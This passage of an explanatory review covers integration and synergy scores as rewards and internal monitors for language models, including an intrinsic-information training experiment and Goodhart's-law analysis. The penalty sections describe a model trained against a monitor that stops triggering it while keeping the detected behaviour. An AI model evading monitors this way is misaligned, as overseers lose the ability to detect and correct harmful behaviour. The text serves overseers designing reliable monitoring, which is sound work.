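The main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. Akbari and colleagues trained it on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, on arithmetic puzzles called Countdown and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

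| Training | MATH tokens | MATH accuracy | Countdown accuracy | GPQA tokens | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,831 | 89% | 30% | 5,753 | 17% |
| Accuracy only | 2,930 | 90% | 37% | 5,172 | 40% |
| Lower entropy | 2,889 | 92% | 43% | 6,142 | 38% |
| Intrinsic information, 4 units | 2,248 | 89% | 35% | 3,988 | 23% |
| Intrinsic information, 5 units | 2,059 | 89% | 30% | 4,846 | 23% |

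With five units, replies to MATH problems became 27% shorter with no loss of accuracy. Akbari and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the untrained model, which makes the method seem to have almost no downside. The model trained only on accuracy is a fairer comparison, because their reward also included accuracy. That model scored 40% on GPQA, compared with 23% for both versions trained on intrinsic information. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Some of the low scores may come from answers that were incomplete or in the wrong format.

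Training on intrinsic information also lowered accuracy when the most common of five sampled answers to each Countdown puzzle was used. Voting raised the untrained model from 30% to 58%, but the two trained versions reached only 33% and 39%. Their answers may have become too similar for voting to help.

Akbari and colleagues conclude that models with improved cause-effect power write more concisely. They evaluate the models by accuracy, length, entropy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), but give no figures for intrinsic information before and after training, so readers can't tell whether the score rose or by how much. The experiment shows that adding the reward changed behaviour, but not that a higher score caused the change.

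### Why the replies became shorter

Akbari and colleagues suggest that the reward ties each token more closely to its neighbours, so the model leaves out unnecessary steps. It is also possible, though this is an inference they did not test, that short replies may look deterministic only because they contain too few transitions to show otherwise.

Suppose there are four states and a short reply goes through each of them once. Every state has only one observed successor, so it appears to determine the next state completely. Each transition gets the maximum intrinsic information of 2 ibits, even if the order was random. In a very long random reply, all four states would follow each state about equally often, and the score per transition would be close to zero. With five units there are 32 states and 1,024 possible transitions, so most of them never occur even in a reply of several hundred tokens.

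The preliminary trials offer a partial test. They used a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and easier mathematics problems, and built the transition matrix in three ways:

| Replies that share a matrix | Change in length |
|---|---|
| One reply | About −60% |
| All replies to the same prompt | More than −30% |
| All replies in a training batch | +5% |

*Changes are relative to training on accuracy only.*

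One would expect this pattern if the effect came from small samples. A shorter reply directly makes its own matrix look more deterministic, but it hardly affects a matrix shared by many replies. If the reward had taught the model to reason more tightly, the shared matrix should have produced shorter replies as well. The model trained for lower entropy also supports this explanation, because its text became more predictable without becoming shorter on any of the three benchmarks.

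There is also evidence against the small-sample explanation. The reward adds up the scores of all tokens, which by itself favours long replies, and a long reply could still earn a higher total than a short one with a better average. The strength or noise of the reward may also have differed between the three kinds of matrix. One could test the explanation directly by cutting finished replies to different lengths, shuffling their tokens and calculating the reward each time. If short shuffled replies still earned a high reward, the explanation would be largely right.

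### Ordinary choices that move the scores

A developer can also change a score without calculating it. Riedl and Rosas note that dropout raises redundancy, because a network that may lose any unit during training does better if several units carry the same information. Two models could give equally good answers but differ in redundancy because only one was trained with dropout. In Clauw and colleagues' grokking experiments, weight decay changed the number and size of the peaks in synergy.

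Expert routing could affect the scores even more directly. If a router sends each token to exactly one of two experts, uses them equally often, and an analyst records zero for the idle expert, then each expert's series shows whether the other was active. The two series therefore share 1 bit of information at every token. That bit disappears if the developer changes the router so that both experts process every token. The loss would result from the new routing rule, regardless of any change in the quality of the answers.

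Training a model to give shorter answers, perhaps only to save money, leaves the analyst with fewer tokens per reply, and short recordings of activations inflate many estimates of synergy. Training changes like this one are not suspicious, but each could set off an alarm or hide a real change that happened at the same time. An overseer therefore needs a record of the training settings as well as the score.

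### Penalising a score

There is less evidence on penalties. Schneider and colleagues penalised some PID terms and still obtained accurate networks, so a network can perform well with a low value of a particular term. Riedl and Rosas propose penalising synergy to test whether this delays grokking. Neither experiment would show whether a penalty removes a harmful behaviour or only the activation pattern that used to accompany it.

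A model trained against an internal monitor may stop triggering it while keeping the behaviour it detected. This could be easier with integration scores than with a probe for false claims, because a penalty on the probe at least targets information related to the falsehood. A model could satisfy a penalty on synergy through any change that makes its heads more alike, and most of these changes have nothing to do with honesty.

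### When a proxy stays informative

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this is true. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the real goal and ξ is the error. They then look only at the cases with the highest M and ask whether M still says anything about G. The answer depends mainly on how often very large errors occur.

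If the goal G and the error ξ both follow bell curves, large errors are rare, and the correlation between M and G among the top cases falls towards zero very slowly. Large errors are more common if the error is exponential. Suppose G lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the error averages 0.1. Once M is above 1, the expected value of G stays at about 0.90 however high M goes. If the error has a heavier tail than the goal, so that extreme values of M usually come from extreme errors, the correlation can become negative, and further optimisation then does harm.

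Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. They distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as the measure rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays correlated with the goal, which reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
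| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

Normally distributed errors lead to the benign outcome, even when they are correlated with the goal G, as long as G varies more than the error. For example, if G has a variance of 1 and an independent error has a variance of 0.25, G rises by about 0.8 on average for each unit increase in M. The strong outcome occurs in an example where large errors tend to come with low values of G, so selecting for a high M selects for a bad G.

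Even a high correlation in ordinary conditions offers limited protection when cases are selected by their scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting a smaller share of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the original correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. As a rough illustration, the correlation of 0.937 between Φ and performance in the maze would put the limit at the top 37% of agents. That correlation compared ranks, so the formula does not strictly apply, but picking the run with the highest Φ out of 64 would clearly be much more selective.

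Nobody has measured how the errors of integration scores are distributed. Aaronson's circuits show that Φ can be extremely high in a system that does almost nothing, and errors of this kind make heavy tails possible. The circuits don't show whether training would find such cases. Rank differences have a fixed maximum, so their errors are limited, but they could still stop tracking the property the overseer cares about.

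A score can also become less informative the more a model is optimised for it. Millions of training steps that reward the score optimise for it far more than a single choice between two saved copies of a model. Developers who want to keep a score informative should therefore leave it out of the training reward and avoid using it to choose between models. They could also make edits that leave every output unchanged, such as splitting an attention head into two copies, and measure how far the score moves. If it moves past the alarm threshold, the alarm can go off without any change in the model's behaviour.
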